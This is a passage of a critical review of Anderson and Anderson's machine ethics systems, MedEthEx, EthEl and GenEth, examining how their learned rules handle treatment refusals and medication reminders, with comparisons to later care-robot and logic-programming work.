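Most of the generalisation from four cases to 18 is routine. If an action is right in one case, and a second case favours the same action at least as strongly on every duty, it should be right in the second case too. Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference. For example, if a fully autonomous refusal should stand when the patient will die, it should also stand when he will only miss some mild relief.

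That inference alone, applied to the four training cases, settles 16 of the 18. (This count is not the Andersons'.) All nine fully autonomous refusals follow from the antibiotic case. The two acceptable refusals that are not fully autonomous follow from symptom relief, and five of the seven refusals to challenge follow from chemotherapy or facial surgery.

In the remaining two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and will lead to either some or severe harm, but no benefit is lost. An example might be a man who refuses a blood-pressure drug because of a false rumour. The drug would not make him feel better, but it would probably prevent a stroke. No training case is like this. The chemotherapy patient stood to lose a benefit as well as suffer harm, so his case does not show that harm alone would have been enough.

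Because of how the program searches, MedEthEx's principle still has the health worker try again with the man who refuses the blood-pressure drug. Anderson and colleagues say their implementation is biased towards limiting as few duties as possible, and they acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also fit. If the harm clause had also required a beneficence difference of at least +1, it would have fitted all four training cases equally well but left the principle with no answer for this patient.

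I expect most doctors would agree with the program about the drug. But Anderson and colleagues also say the learned rule supports Ross's view that violations of nonmaleficence carry more weight than violations of beneficence, because any harm justifies a challenge, while a lost benefit does so only if it is large. The symptom-relief case does show that a small lost benefit is not enough by itself. The claim that a small harm is enough, however, comes from the program's bias toward short clauses, so the training cases provide only half of the support for Ross's view.

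### Whose judgments they were

Anderson and colleagues name only Buchanan, Brock and their own project's ethicist as judges of the training cases and the 14 remaining cases.

The match on all 18 cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that a short rule of four clauses can summarise one consistent view of when to challenge a refusal, which was open to doubt, but it does not show that independent experts would endorse the rule. When Anderson and Anderson later put test questions from four domains to five ethicists, treatment refusal was the domain they contested most.

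The same limit applies to the claim that the result lends credence to Rawls's method. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to test a principle on new cases in which it could fail. But 16 of the 18 answers are almost fixed once someone accepts the four training verdicts, and the ethicist who judged the other two had also helped supply those verdicts. A harder test would have used patients whose circumstances fit the scoring less neatly, or judges from outside the project.

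### The rule outside the refusal dilemma

Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and the Andersons later used it in EthEl. Other dilemmas can produce any duty difference from −4 to +4, but when a patient refuses treatment, the differences on harm and benefit are always 0, ±2 or ±4, and the autonomy difference is always ±2 or ±3.

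With some of those other values, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose that action A is better than action B by 1 point on nonmaleficence, B is better than A by 3 points on beneficence, and they are equal on autonomy:

- A's differences are +1, −3 and 0, which satisfy both the harm clause and the small-losses clause, so A supersedes B.
- B's differences are −1, +3 and 0, which satisfy both the benefit clause and the small-losses clause, so B supersedes A.

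The Andersons did not give this example or the calculations that follow. The three duty differences have 729 possible combinations. In 151 of them, or about one in five, each action supersedes the other, and in the remaining 578 exactly one action supersedes the other. So under the principle, at least one action always supersedes the other, even for combinations far from any case an ethicist has judged.

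In one of the 151 combinations, the actions have identical scores, and a tie seems right. Perhaps the other 150 are ties too. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson describe a principle as able to sort actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions. They also say that the resulting relation is transitive.

MedEthEx's principle cannot sort actions in that way. Three actions might be equal on beneficence and autonomy but score 0, −1 and −2 on nonmaleficence. The small-losses clause allows a difference of −1, so the action scoring −1 supersedes the one scoring 0, and the action scoring −2 supersedes the one scoring −1. But the action scoring −2 does not supersede the one scoring 0, because a difference of −2 is too large. If the first two actions were really tied, and the last two were as well, then the actions scoring 0 and −2 would also be tied.

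It is also strange to call the two actions tied, since the one scoring −1 does a little more harm than the one scoring 0 and is no better on any other duty.

The adviser's response in such a case depends on its programming. Anderson and colleagues write that its decision procedure looks for an action that supersedes all the others, and here there could be two. If the program stopped at the first one it found, the advice would depend on the order in which someone had entered the options.

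Anderson and colleagues admit that the program's claims about untested cases are somewhat speculative. A clause covers cases where no negative example has turned up, and when one does, the program modifies the clause. They see this process as in the spirit of reflective equilibrium.

The reply works for the contradiction between A and B. If ethicists decided that A was right, B's differences would become a negative example, which the program could exclude by raising the nonmaleficence minimum to 0 in both the small-losses clause and the benefit clause. The results for all 18 refusal cases would stay the same, and A would supersede B, but B would no longer supersede A.

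I find the reply less convincing for a principle already in use, because the correction has to wait until someone notices the problem. A computer can find contradictions without an ethicist by checking all 729 combinations, almost instantly, and listing the ones where each action supersedes the other. The team could then have asked ethicists about those. Anderson and colleagues gave automatic consistency checks as a reason for using logical rules.

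### Why they chose ILP

In 2006, the main reason was still that Anderson and colleagues wanted to assume as little as possible about how the duties relate to one another. They also wanted to be able to read and update the knowledge stored in the program.

By 2014, Anderson and Anderson were also stressing that ILP can learn from few examples and that its rules can be used to explain a decision. They compared ILP with two other machine learning methods.

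A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary, which may be curved. It can handle cases that fixed weights cannot, but users can't tell from the boundary why a case was decided as it was. Other programs can extract rules from the trained machine. Anderson and Anderson object that these rules may overlap or leave gaps, and that extracting them may require setting some training cases aside. Losing cases is a serious problem when there are only four. The objection about overlap also applies to their own system, MedEthEx, whose clauses overlap and, outside the refusal dilemma, contradict each other where they do.

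A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Anderson and Anderson report that a tree learned from six cases about assisted driving covered fewer new cases than the ILP rule and was harder to understand. This is weak evidence for the ILP rule, since covering more new cases is an advantage only if the answers are right.

The refusal cases actually make a better argument for their choice. In J. R. Quinlan's 1986 method, which they cite, the tree begins with the question that best separates the verdicts. Suppose a programmer gave it the health worker's three judgments for each of the four training cases, along with the right answers. The best first question would be how much harm will follow:

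- If the harm is severe, accept the refusal, as in the antibiotic case.
- If there is some harm, try again, as in the chemotherapy case.
- If there is no harm, ask about benefit: accept if the lost benefit is small, as with symptom relief, and try again if it is large, as with facial surgery.

This tree fits the training cases perfectly, but it leads to terrible decisions. A doctor following it would accept a refusal based on an irrational fear even when the patient would die, yet would press a patient who had freely decided to risk a mild complication. By my count, it gets seven of the 18 cases wrong and has no basis for deciding two more.

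The tree fails because the method doesn't include the assumption that severe harm is a stronger reason to try again than mild harm. A MedEthEx clause contains only minimums, so an action that wins will still win if the case for it gets stronger. Much of MedEthEx's better result comes from this assumption, which is built into the form of the rules and doesn't depend on ILP. A tree constrained by the same assumption might have done just as well.

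The Andersons use very little of what ILP can do. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub and colleagues prefer ILP to decision trees because it can learn how the parts of a situation are related, learn recursive rules, and build on background knowledge that includes general principles. MedEthEx's clauses only list minimum values. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge this in *GenEth* but argue that ethical principles do not seem to need anything more elaborate.

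The claim about few examples also needs a qualification, because four cases contain the same information whichever method is used. Where they leave a question open, the answer has to come from an assumption built into the method. The program relied on such an assumption in the case of the man who refused the blood-pressure drug.

I think the best of their reasons is that a decision can be traced back to a case. If a health worker asks why she should accept the refusal of the patient with the mild complication, the program can show her the autonomy clause and the antibiotic case behind it. She can then dispute the verdict on the antibiotic or argue that her own patient is different. For the man who refuses the blood-pressure drug, the trace would lead to the chemotherapy patient, and she might well notice that the two are not much alike. A support vector machine would give her the same advice,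 but without a case to compare with her patient's.

### Later learners

Several later projects combine ILP with answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can express rules with exceptions. Such a rule might apply when certain facts are true and others can safely be assumed false. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, think this approach suits ethics because ethical rules usually tolerate exceptions.

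One example is a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters requests and replies and marks each reply as ethical or unethical, and an inductive logic programming system called ILED revises its rules after each case. In the first case, the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer marks the reply as unethical. ILED's first rule classifies every answer as unethical. When the trainer then marks an answer supported by evidence as ethical, ILED narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. ILED learns from later cases that an emotional appeal can be acceptable but spreading a false belief is not.

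The rule narrows much as it does in MedEthEx, but ILED learns which single replies are unethical, whereas MedEthEx learns which of two actions is better when duties conflict. Dyoub and colleagues ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and left testing in real conversations for later. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a system that evaluates conversations and uses this approach to learn a new rule when it has no suitable one for a case.

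A closer relative of "supersedes" appears in ILASP, a program that learns answer set programs. ILASP's *User Preference Learning* page shows how it can learn a traveller's preferences from pairs of journeys in which the traveller prefers one to the other. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses such pairs, called "ordering examples", to explain what a neural network has learned about people's preferences. With that approach, someone could train an opaque model first and look for readable rules afterwards. Dyoub and colleagues warn in their 2020 survey that explanations of this kind often do not match the original model closely. *XAI-LAW* (2026) applies ILASP to legal decisions, where people also reason from decided cases.

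Some newer methods also tolerate mistakes in the examples. *Bridging Logic Programming and Deep Learning for Explainability through ILASP* (2025) describes Learning from Answer Sets, a framework designed for noisy data. MedEthEx, by contrast, needs clauses that fit every example. If two ethicists gave opposite verdicts on cases with the same scores, no set of clauses could match both, and someone would have to change a score, add a duty or drop a verdict.

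When ethicists disagree, a method that tolerates noise could follow the majority and treat the dissenting judgment as an error. But the dissenting ethicist may have noticed something that the scores leave out. As a compromise, Anderson and Anderson suggest in *GenEth* attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority that agreed on the cases behind it.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) also uses answer set programming for prima facie duties, but its program does not learn a principle. The program assigns weights to the facts of the situation but none to the duties in advance. It then shows the user several ways to resolve the conflict, with a measure of how seriously each one violates a duty, and the user decides which violation to accept.

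## Deciding when a robot should remind a patient or alert a doctor

EthEl makes two choices about a patient's medication. Once a dose is due, it can remind her or wait. If she disregards the reminder, it can notify the overseer, most likely her doctor, or leave her alone. The Andersons treated both choices as versions of the refusal dilemma. Waiting or leaving her alone is like accepting a refusal, while reminding her or notifying the overseer is like trying again. The same three duties conflict, so EthEl could use MedEthEx's principle.

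Other reminder systems of the time tracked what the person was doing to try to pick a convenient moment, but they took no account of ethical duties. At the 2008 symposium where Anderson and Anderson presented EthEl, a panel watched a video of a simple reminder robot, which Michael Anderson described in a blog post, *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium* (2008). The robot asked a woman to show it her empty pill box and then lectured her on the importance of taking her medication, while a relative watched over the internet. Anderson thought the lecture was paternalistic if she was a competent adult, and he saw no sign that she knew the relative was watching.

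### What the doctor enters

For each drug, the overseer gives EthEl five facts:

- the time of the dose;
- the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, such as none, some or considerable;
- the number of hours until the harm becomes that great;
- the greatest good she expects the drug to do;
- the number of hours until that good is lost.

When a dose is due, a delay has not yet caused the patient any harm or loss of benefit, so reminding and waiting both score 0 on nonmaleficence and beneficence. As the hours pass, the scores for reminding rise and those for waiting fall. The Andersons say the rate of change depends on the greatest possible harm or good and the number of hours it takes to occur. The illustrations below assume the simplest such rule, in which the scores change at a constant rate.

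Suppose the greatest harm scores M (1 for some harm, 2 for considerable harm) and takes T hours to occur. After t hours, reminding scores M × t/T on nonmaleficence and waiting scores −M × t/T, so the duty difference in favour of reminding is 2 × M × t/T. Beneficence is scored in the same way.

The scores for respect for autonomy don't change with time. Reminding scores −1, like trying again in MedEthEx. In the illustrations, waiting scores +1, the score for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, so the difference is −2. Waiting isn't scored +2 because the difference would then be −3, and no clause of the learned principle would ever allow a reminder.

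With that difference, the robot should remind the patient when the nonmaleficence difference reaches 1 (the harm clause) or the beneficence difference reaches 3 (the benefit clause). The next table shows how much of the T hours must pass before each threshold is reached.

| | Some | Considerable |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | half | a quarter |
| Lost benefit | no reminder | three-quarters |

A small lost benefit never leads to a reminder because its difference stops rising at 2.

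### Two drugs, hour by hour

This example uses two invented drugs, both due at 8:00. Missing the first drug's dose causes considerable harm within four hours, and the doctor enters no benefit from taking it beyond avoiding that harm. The differences are listed in the usual order of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

| Time | Choice | Differences in favour of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
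| 8:00 | Remind or wait | 0, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 8:30 | Remind or wait | +0.5, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 9:00 | Remind or wait | +1, 0, −2 | Remind (the patient refuses) |
| 9:30 | Notify or not | +0.5, 0, −2 | Do not notify yet |
| 10:00 | Notify or not | +1, 0, −2 | Notify the doctor |

The doctor hears about the refusal two hours before the harm reaches its worst. (At 9:00 exactly, waiting still satisfies the small-losses clause, so each action supersedes the other. A moment later, only reminding does.)

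This timeline assumes that the scores for notifying the doctor start from zero when the patient disregards the reminder, which fits the Andersons' statement that those scores begin to change then. If the scores included the hour that had already passed, the robot would alert the doctor at the first refusal.

After 9:00, the principle favours another reminder at every moment, so something else has to space the reminders out. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) imagine EthEl reminding a patient called Edith every five minutes for two hours before it decides whether to tell anyone. The autonomy score for reminding stays at −1 throughout their example, even though Edith would receive 24 reminders.

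The second drug relieves a mild itch. Missing it does no harm, but the patient loses some benefit over four hours. The beneficence difference in favour of reminding is 0.5 at 9:00, 1 at 10:00 and 2 at noon, when it stops rising. EthEl never reminds the patient or notifies the doctor.

That is a good result if she has decided not to take the drug, but a poor one if she wants it and forgot. The silence comes from the training case of the virus patient who believed a false rumour. He had made a decision, however badly informed, but a woman who forgets her pill has not. Reminding her would help her do what she meant to do, so it is odd to score the reminder as a violation of her autonomy.

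EthEl would respond late even if the doctor entered considerable benefit for the second drug. It would remind the patient at 11:00 and, if the patient refused, would not be ready to notify the doctor until 14:00, two hours after the benefit was completely lost. In Lucas and Comstock's account, the process ends once the benefit is lost, so the doctor would never be notified.

The timing also depends on the minimum nonmaleficence difference in the harm clause, which the ethicists' verdicts did not settle. The program set it at +1, but +2 would have picked out the same cases in the refusal dilemma, where the difference is never 1, so the choice did not affect the adviser. In EthEl, where the scores rise gradually, a minimum of +2 would move the first drug's reminder from 9:00 to 10:00 and the alert from 10:00 to noon, when the harm is at its worst.

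### A refusal without an interview

MedEthEx's interview established whether a refusal was fully autonomous, but none of EthEl's five entries covers this. The robot can detect that the patient has disregarded a reminder but has no information about why, so someone has to set the autonomy scores in advance.

Lucas and Comstock get the robot EthEl to issue reminders by adding up each action's scores. In their example, reminding Edith scores −1 on autonomy and waiting scores +2. At first, reminding totals −1 and waiting totals 2, so EthEl waits. Later the scores for reminding become 1, 1 and −1, for a total of 1, and finally 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 3.

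But the Andersons had rejected such sums. With these autonomy scores, the learned clauses would keep EthEl silent however much harm Edith suffered. Since the later demonstration robot did issue reminders, it probably scored waiting at +1 or used a modified rule. Scoring waiting at +1 would mean treating every missed dose as the result of a decision that was not fully autonomous.

That is a reasonable default for forgotten doses, but it can reverse MedEthEx's advice when a patient refuses a dose. MedEthEx advised accepting the refusal of the religious patient with the mild complication. Given the same facts and the same principle, EthEl would remind him halfway through the period in which the harm develops and later report him to his doctor, only because nobody asked him for his reasons.

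In EthEl's defence, an alert passes the case to a doctor without forcing the patient to take a pill. The doctor can talk to the patient and find out whether he has thought the decision through. EthEl can't judge this itself, so asking for help seems sensible.

With an alert, a third party still learns what the patient did in his own home, which the patient may mind more than another reminder. The original scale has no separate score for this disclosure, because trying again always scores −1. But a duty table for the Andersons' later robot, which has a full set of daily actions, scores reminding 0 on autonomy, warning −1 and notifying −2 (published by Internet2, 2017).

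Lucas and Comstock have a more basic objection. They think a care robot should eventually have a single duty, to secure an adequate level of expected welfare for everyone affected. Their imagined robot, HedonMed, would respect autonomy because feeling in control of your life is a large part of being happy, but on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous patient to protect her welfare. It would also consider people other than the patient, so it would give a drug to Peter, who would die without it, rather than to Paul, who wanted it for a small, tolerable pain.

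Some critics of EthEl are right that its principle lets a fully autonomous refusal stand whatever the harm to the patient, but wrong that it stops calculating when it reaches a conclusion that violates a prima facie duty. Every option EthEl considers can violate some duty, and it uses the principle to choose between such options.

HedonMed would not solve the problem of the missing interview either. It would need to know far more about Edith's body and mind than EthEl does, and Lucas and Comstock concede that the technology for this did not exist. Until it does, they would have the robot use rules of thumb much like EthEl's duties.

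### Wrong estimates and failing memories

EthEl will mistime its reminders and alerts if the doctor enters the wrong figures. If she entered eight hours instead of four for the first drug, the reminder would come at 10:00 and the alert at noon. If she also entered "some harm" instead of "considerable harm", the patient would get no reminder until noon, when the harm would already have reached its maximum. If she entered one hour instead of four, the reminder would come at 8:15 and the alert at 8:30. After a few such early alerts, the doctor might start to ignore them.

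None of the five entries records how the patient is actually doing, so EthEl can't detect such a mistake. They also omit how many doses she has already missed, though skipping a third blood-pressure pill in a row may be much more serious than skipping one.

The wording of the entries could also mislead a careful doctor, because she enters the greatest harm that *could* occur but the greatest good that she *expects*. Missing a heart drug could nearly always do considerable harm, even when it probably won't. If she took the wording literally, the robot would issue early reminders and alerts for most of her patients' heart drugs. MedEthEx's questions were about probable harm and probable benefit.

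Dementia is a harder problem, because the original dilemma was about competent adults. A patient with dementia may refuse a pill because she believes she has already taken it, or agree to take it and forget a minute later. EthEl would treat her like a competent patient who refused the same drug. The doctor could get earlier alerts by exaggerating the harm or shortening the time before it occurs, but the justification for those alerts would then rest on false figures about the drug.

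Many patients fall between full competence and dementia. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, mild cognitive impairment, a decline greater than normal ageing would explain, affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Some people with this impairment could reliably decide about a painkiller but not about a drug whose effects are harder to understand. A single autonomy score, fixed in advance for every patient and drug, can't represent this difference.

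### The Nao demonstration

Aldebaran Robotics made Nao, the toddler-sized robot that brought patients their medication and e-mailed the overseer in the Andersons' 2010 demonstration.

In *The ethical robot*, a University of Connecticut news release, Buckley and Eckhardt (2010) report that the learned principle determined how often Nao reminded people and when it notified someone such as a doctor. They don't explain how Nao detected that a patient had swallowed a pill or was refusing one. Nao's hearing seems to have been at an early stage, since AZoRobotics describes a separate student project to help it recognise sounds such as a patient crying out for help. The overseer supplied the medical facts. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of how Nao made decisions than of whether it could understand what was happening around it.

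The best-known example connected with Nao is the scene that opens the Andersons' article in Scientific American. Two residents of a care home want to watch different television programmes. The robot gives the remote control to one of them and explains to the other that she got to watch her favourite show the day before. The scene was not part of the demonstration, and the Andersons say it was still theoretical. MedEthEx's principle could not have produced the robot's decision, because sharing a television fairly is a matter of justice, the one medical duty the Andersons had left out.

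The Andersons claimed that their robot was the first to rely on an ethical principle. Buckley and Eckhardt put the claim too broadly when they write that programming a robot "to behave ethically" was new, since any machine with sensible safety limits behaves ethically in some sense.

Their claim rests on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit ethical agents, which behave acceptably because their programmers built that behaviour in, and explicit ethical agents, which contain an ethical principle and use it to calculate what to do. The Andersons thought EthEl was an explicit ethical agent, though only minimally and in a narrow domain.

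Under the assumptions used in the two timelines, the principle adds very little once the robot is running. The autonomy difference never changes, and the doctor's figures determine how fast the other differences grow, so the time of the first reminder is fixed once she has entered them. For the first drug, an alarm clock set for 9:00 would give the reminder at the same time.

The Andersons would reply that an alarm clock can't justify itself. They thought that people will trust a machine only if it can cite principles, and that principles also help it in situations its programmers did not foresee. The first point has some force, because if a nurse asked why the robot had spoken at 9:00, it could in principle cite the harm clause. But she would learn little about a forgotten pill from the chemotherapy case behind that clause.

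Testing the second point would require an unforeseen situation, and choosing when to remind one patient about one drug hardly provides that. Anderson and Anderson themselves regarded the work with Nao as preliminary to GenEth.

### A robot with an adjustable character

Robots with some of EthEl's abilities are now used in people's homes. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver when the user feels unwell. People who live with such a robot may want quite different things from it.

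Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, calls the Andersons' approach the most detailed and promising attempt at a moral care robot, but she criticises it for ignoring differences between patients. Once EthEl has its rule, it applies that rule to everyone in the same way. A patient who is anxious about her health might welcome early reminders that would irritate someone who prizes her independence. Misselhorn also thinks that three duties are too few, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and they leave out privacy and dignity.

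She proposes that the robot first show its user sample conflicts and ask which option the user prefers. The robot would use the answers to build a profile of the user's values, and keep correcting that profile as the user judged the robot's later decisions. Nobody had yet built such a system when she wrote.

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot at University College Dublin that faces a medication dilemma borrowed from the Andersons. An elderly resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the drug. The robot can remind her again, report the incident to a care worker at once, or record it in a log that a care worker reviews several times a week. EthEl lacked this last option, which leaves the resident alone for the moment without hiding the missed dose.

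The robot starts from two rules: obey the resident's instructions, and report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the drug. It can break a rule if two conditions hold. First, its stored cases must support the exception. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience judged these cases, and the robot consults the three most similar to the current one. Second, the exception must suit the robot's "character", which consists of three settings: the weight it gives to autonomy, the weight it gives to well-being, and the level of risk it will accept.

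Ramanayake and Nallur's autonomy scale is more detailed than EthEl's. Obeying the resident scores 1 and recording the missed dose scores 0.5. The first repeated reminder scores −0.1, and each later one scores 0.1 lower than the one before. Reporting the resident scores −0.7, so the seventh repeat is as serious a violation as a report.

They also make the opposite assumption about her reasons, which neither robot asks her about. Recording gets a positive score because they assume she meant to miss the dose, whereas EthEl's principle can produce an alert only if her decision was not fully autonomous.

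They ran six cases, combining three levels of drug importance with either zero or two earlier missed doses. Their examples of low, medium and high importance are a painkiller, blood-pressure medication and insulin. The resident behaved the same way in every case, postponing and acknowledging reminders but never taking the drug. In the table below, "at once" means after she first acknowledged a reminder and then failed to take the drug.

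| Drug and earlier missed doses | Values autonomy, avoids risk | Values autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate on all three | Values well-being, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Keeps reminding | Records after repeated reminders | Records after repeated reminders | Reminds again, then reports |
| Blood-pressure drug, none | Reports later | Reports later | Reports later | Reports at once |
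| Insulin, none | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Painkiller, two | Keeps reminding | Records after one more reminder | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure drug, two | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin, two | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

A robot's character affected its decision only in the three less serious cases. In the more serious cases, the practitioner's judgments agreed with the rule to report, so even the robots that gave the most weight to autonomy followed it. This sensible safeguard prevents anyone from tuning the robot to ignore a missed dose of insulin.

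The strangest result came from the robot that values autonomy and avoids risk. Recording a missed painkiller was too risky for its character, so it kept reminding the resident about a drug she plainly didn't want. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this behavior is not ideal but point out that it is predictable. Predictability might not be much comfort to a resident who asked for a robot that respected her choices.

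Two ethicists rated all 24 results from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The published ratings average 4.25 for one ethicist and 4.0 for the other. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, a 2 that one ethicist gave the moderate robot for repeatedly reminding the resident about the painkiller after two earlier missed doses.

A high rating may show only that the robot acted in character, because Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take the robot's character, rules and stored expert opinions into account. In the case where the resident had already missed two doses of a blood-pressure drug, all four robots did exactly the same thing, but the second ethicist gave the two autonomy-minded robots a 3, the moderate one a 4 and the one that valued well-being a 5. The ethicist had expected the two autonomy-minded robots to overrule the expert.

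Ramanayake and Nallur say that they deliberately simplified the simulation and don't intend it for real use. They also found that no setting would make the robot report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed blood-pressure pill, because any preference for well-being strong enough to produce the first would rule out the second. Few people would want that combination, but someone in severe pain who had good reason to distrust her blood-pressure drug might.

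She probably wouldn't get to choose the settings anyway. In Ramanayake and Nallur's examples, the care facility selects the robot's character to suit its own ethical requirements, so two residents with opposite wishes could get the same robot.

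## Finding the duties from cases and ranking all of a robot's actions

The Andersons chose the three duties that MedEthEx and EthEl started with, and a fixed scale for each. GenEth, short for "general ethical dilemma analyzer", starts with no duties. An ethicist enters cases, and the program infers from her answers which duties are involved and how wide each duty's scale must be. The Andersons thought that their earlier choice of duties and scales had biased the learning program towards them. They also wanted a tool for other domains with different duties. One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver, with duties such as staying in lane and preventing collisions.

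### Features, duties and cases

Anderson and Anderson define five terms, each building on the one before:

- feature: something ethically relevant about an action, such as harm, with a whole number for how far it is present (positive) or absent (negative);
- duty: an obligation to minimise or maximise one feature, with a whole number for how far an action satisfies or violates it;
- action: a list of duty scores, and nothing else;
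- case: two actions and a verdict, stored as the right action's duty scores minus the other's;
- principle: a set of clauses, as in MedEthEx.

GenEth's new step is to derive duties from features. It proposes a duty to maximise a feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and a duty to minimise a feature that is absent from the right action or present in the wrong one. The ethicist confirms or corrects each proposal.

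### Four cases about a missed dose

The Andersons first tested GenEth on a choice EthEl had faced, whether a robot should notify the overseer when a patient has disregarded a reminder. The ethicist entered four cases. Each number in the table is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, before she resolved any contradiction.

| Case | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
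| 1. Missing the dose will harm the patient | Notify | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2. The drug would make her a little more comfortable | Do not notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 3. The drug would end debilitating symptoms | Notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. The drug would help a little, and she does not respond at all | Notify | 0 | +2 | −2 |

For the first case, the ethicist explains that not notifying involves harm. GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, gives it the narrowest possible scale (−1 to +1), and creates the negative example by swapping the actions. It then learns the principle as MedEthEx did. The minimum harm difference starts at −2, which covers both examples. Raising it by one point excludes the swapped example, so the principle requires a harm difference of at least −1.

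GenEth next prompts the ethicist for a case with the opposite verdict, and she enters the case of the drug that offers a little comfort. She names benefit as the relevant feature. The right action provides no benefit, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit, which she rejects. It switches to maximising benefit, but then the right action does worse than the wrong one on the only duty in the case. A wider scale for benefit can't fix that, so GenEth prompts her for another reason not to involve the doctor, and she answers that this respects the patient's autonomy. She then adds autonomy scores to the first case too.

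Raising the minimum for harm to 1 would exclude both swapped cases, but it would also lose the right answer about the comfort drug. The program adds a clause to recover it:

- the harm difference is at least 1; or
- the harm difference is at least −1 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

This principle doesn't include benefit, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a case in which benefit favours the right action. She enters the case of the drug that would end debilitating symptoms, which has the same scores as the comfort drug case but the opposite verdict. GenEth reports a contradiction, because two cases that are identical in every relevant respect can't have different right answers. She can withdraw one of the verdicts, name a feature that is present in only one case, or widen a scale to show a difference in degree. She widens the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2, which raises the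 difference in the third case to +4.

The fourth case contradicts the second again. The drug offers the same small benefit, but this patient doesn't answer the robot at all, and the ethicist thinks the overseer should know. A wider scale won't separate the cases this time, so she names a new feature, interaction, and GenEth adds a duty to maximise it. The final principle favours notifying if at least one of these clauses holds:

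- the harm difference is at least 1;
- the interaction difference is at least 1;
- the benefit difference is at least 3;
- the harm difference is at least −1, benefit at least −3, autonomy at least −1 and interaction at least −1.

### What a contradiction can and cannot reveal

GenEth is closer to Rawls's method than MedEthEx was, because it lets the ethicist withdraw her earlier verdicts. But GenEth prompts her to reconsider only when two cases conflict, whereas Rawls also allowed a compelling principle to overturn a verdict.

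Withdrawing a verdict is also the least tempting of the three options, because any two real situations differ in some way, and an ethicist who wants to keep both verdicts can always find a feature to separate them. Interaction is a good addition, since a patient who doesn't respond may be ill, and that would matter whatever the drug. But the program couldn't distinguish it from a feature that someone invented to preserve a single awkward verdict. GenEth can show exactly where ethicists disagree, as Anderson and Anderson hope, only if the ethicists add features sparingly.

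The check that Anderson and Anderson describe covers only cases with identical scores, so it misses some contradictions. Suppose an ethicist says the robot should notify the overseer when a missed dose will do some harm, but not when it will do severe harm, with everything else equal. The check would not flag these verdicts because the scores differ. But no set of clauses can fit both, since any clause that favours notifying in the milder case also favours it in the severe one. The program could find such pairs by checking whether one case is at least as strong as another on every duty but has the opposite verdict.

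### The same principle without the autonomy clause

GenEth also produced a principle for treatment reconsideration, MedEthEx's original dilemma. The Andersons used the medication test to see whether GenEth could rediscover MedEthEx's principle without being given the duties. They report that, for this dilemma, the three clauses GenEth had reached after the third case give answers equivalent to those of MedEthEx's principle.

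GenEth covers a smaller dilemma than MedEthEx. MedEthEx scored accepting a refusal +1 or +2 on autonomy, depending on whether the refusal was fully autonomous. GenEth's autonomy scale stops at +1 because, according to Anderson and Anderson, a principle for autonomous systems doesn't need the wider range. The narrower scale can't distinguish fully autonomous refusals from others, so GenEth loses the MedEthEx clause that protected fully autonomous refusals however much harm would follow. Any harm is now enough reason for the robot to notify the overseer. With EthEl, an autonomy score could keep the robot silent about a harmful missed dose. That can't happen with GenEth, but only because its principle treats all refusals alike.

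The rediscovery is also less impressive than it sounds. GenEth had no list of duties, but the person answering its questions knew the earlier work, and the cases closely resemble MedEthEx's, so it is hardly surprising that this person named autonomy as a reason for not notifying. A better test would check whether an ethicist who had never seen MedEthEx named the same features in the same dilemma.

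Even the Andersons' own versions of the principle differ. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they list interaction as a feature but give only the three clauses about harm, benefit and autonomy. A robot using those clauses would not notify anyone when the patient fails to respond, if her drug offers only a little comfort.

### A robot that ranks everything it can do

EthEl chose between two options. The Andersons' later eldercare robot compares all its actions with one another, including looking after itself. The Andersons argue that even a machine's most basic choices have an ethical side, since staying fully awake instead of sleeping, for example, uses energy and shortens the system's life.

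Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine such a robot in an assisted living facility. It leaves its charger to visit the residents and offer help. One resident is in distress and asks for a nurse, so preventing harm becomes more important than the robot's rounds. The robot finds a nurse, then resumes its rounds. Later it accepts a resident's request to postpone a drug that would make him more comfortable. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, it tells a nurse. Anderson and Anderson stress that the principle selects the best action available. A robot that used ethics only to rule out bad actions would have no ethical reason to fetch a nurse.

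The robot that they built with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute has six actions:

- charge: recharge the battery until it is sufficiently full;
- remind: tell the patient that a medication is due, and bring it;
- engage: approach a patient who has not moved for some time;
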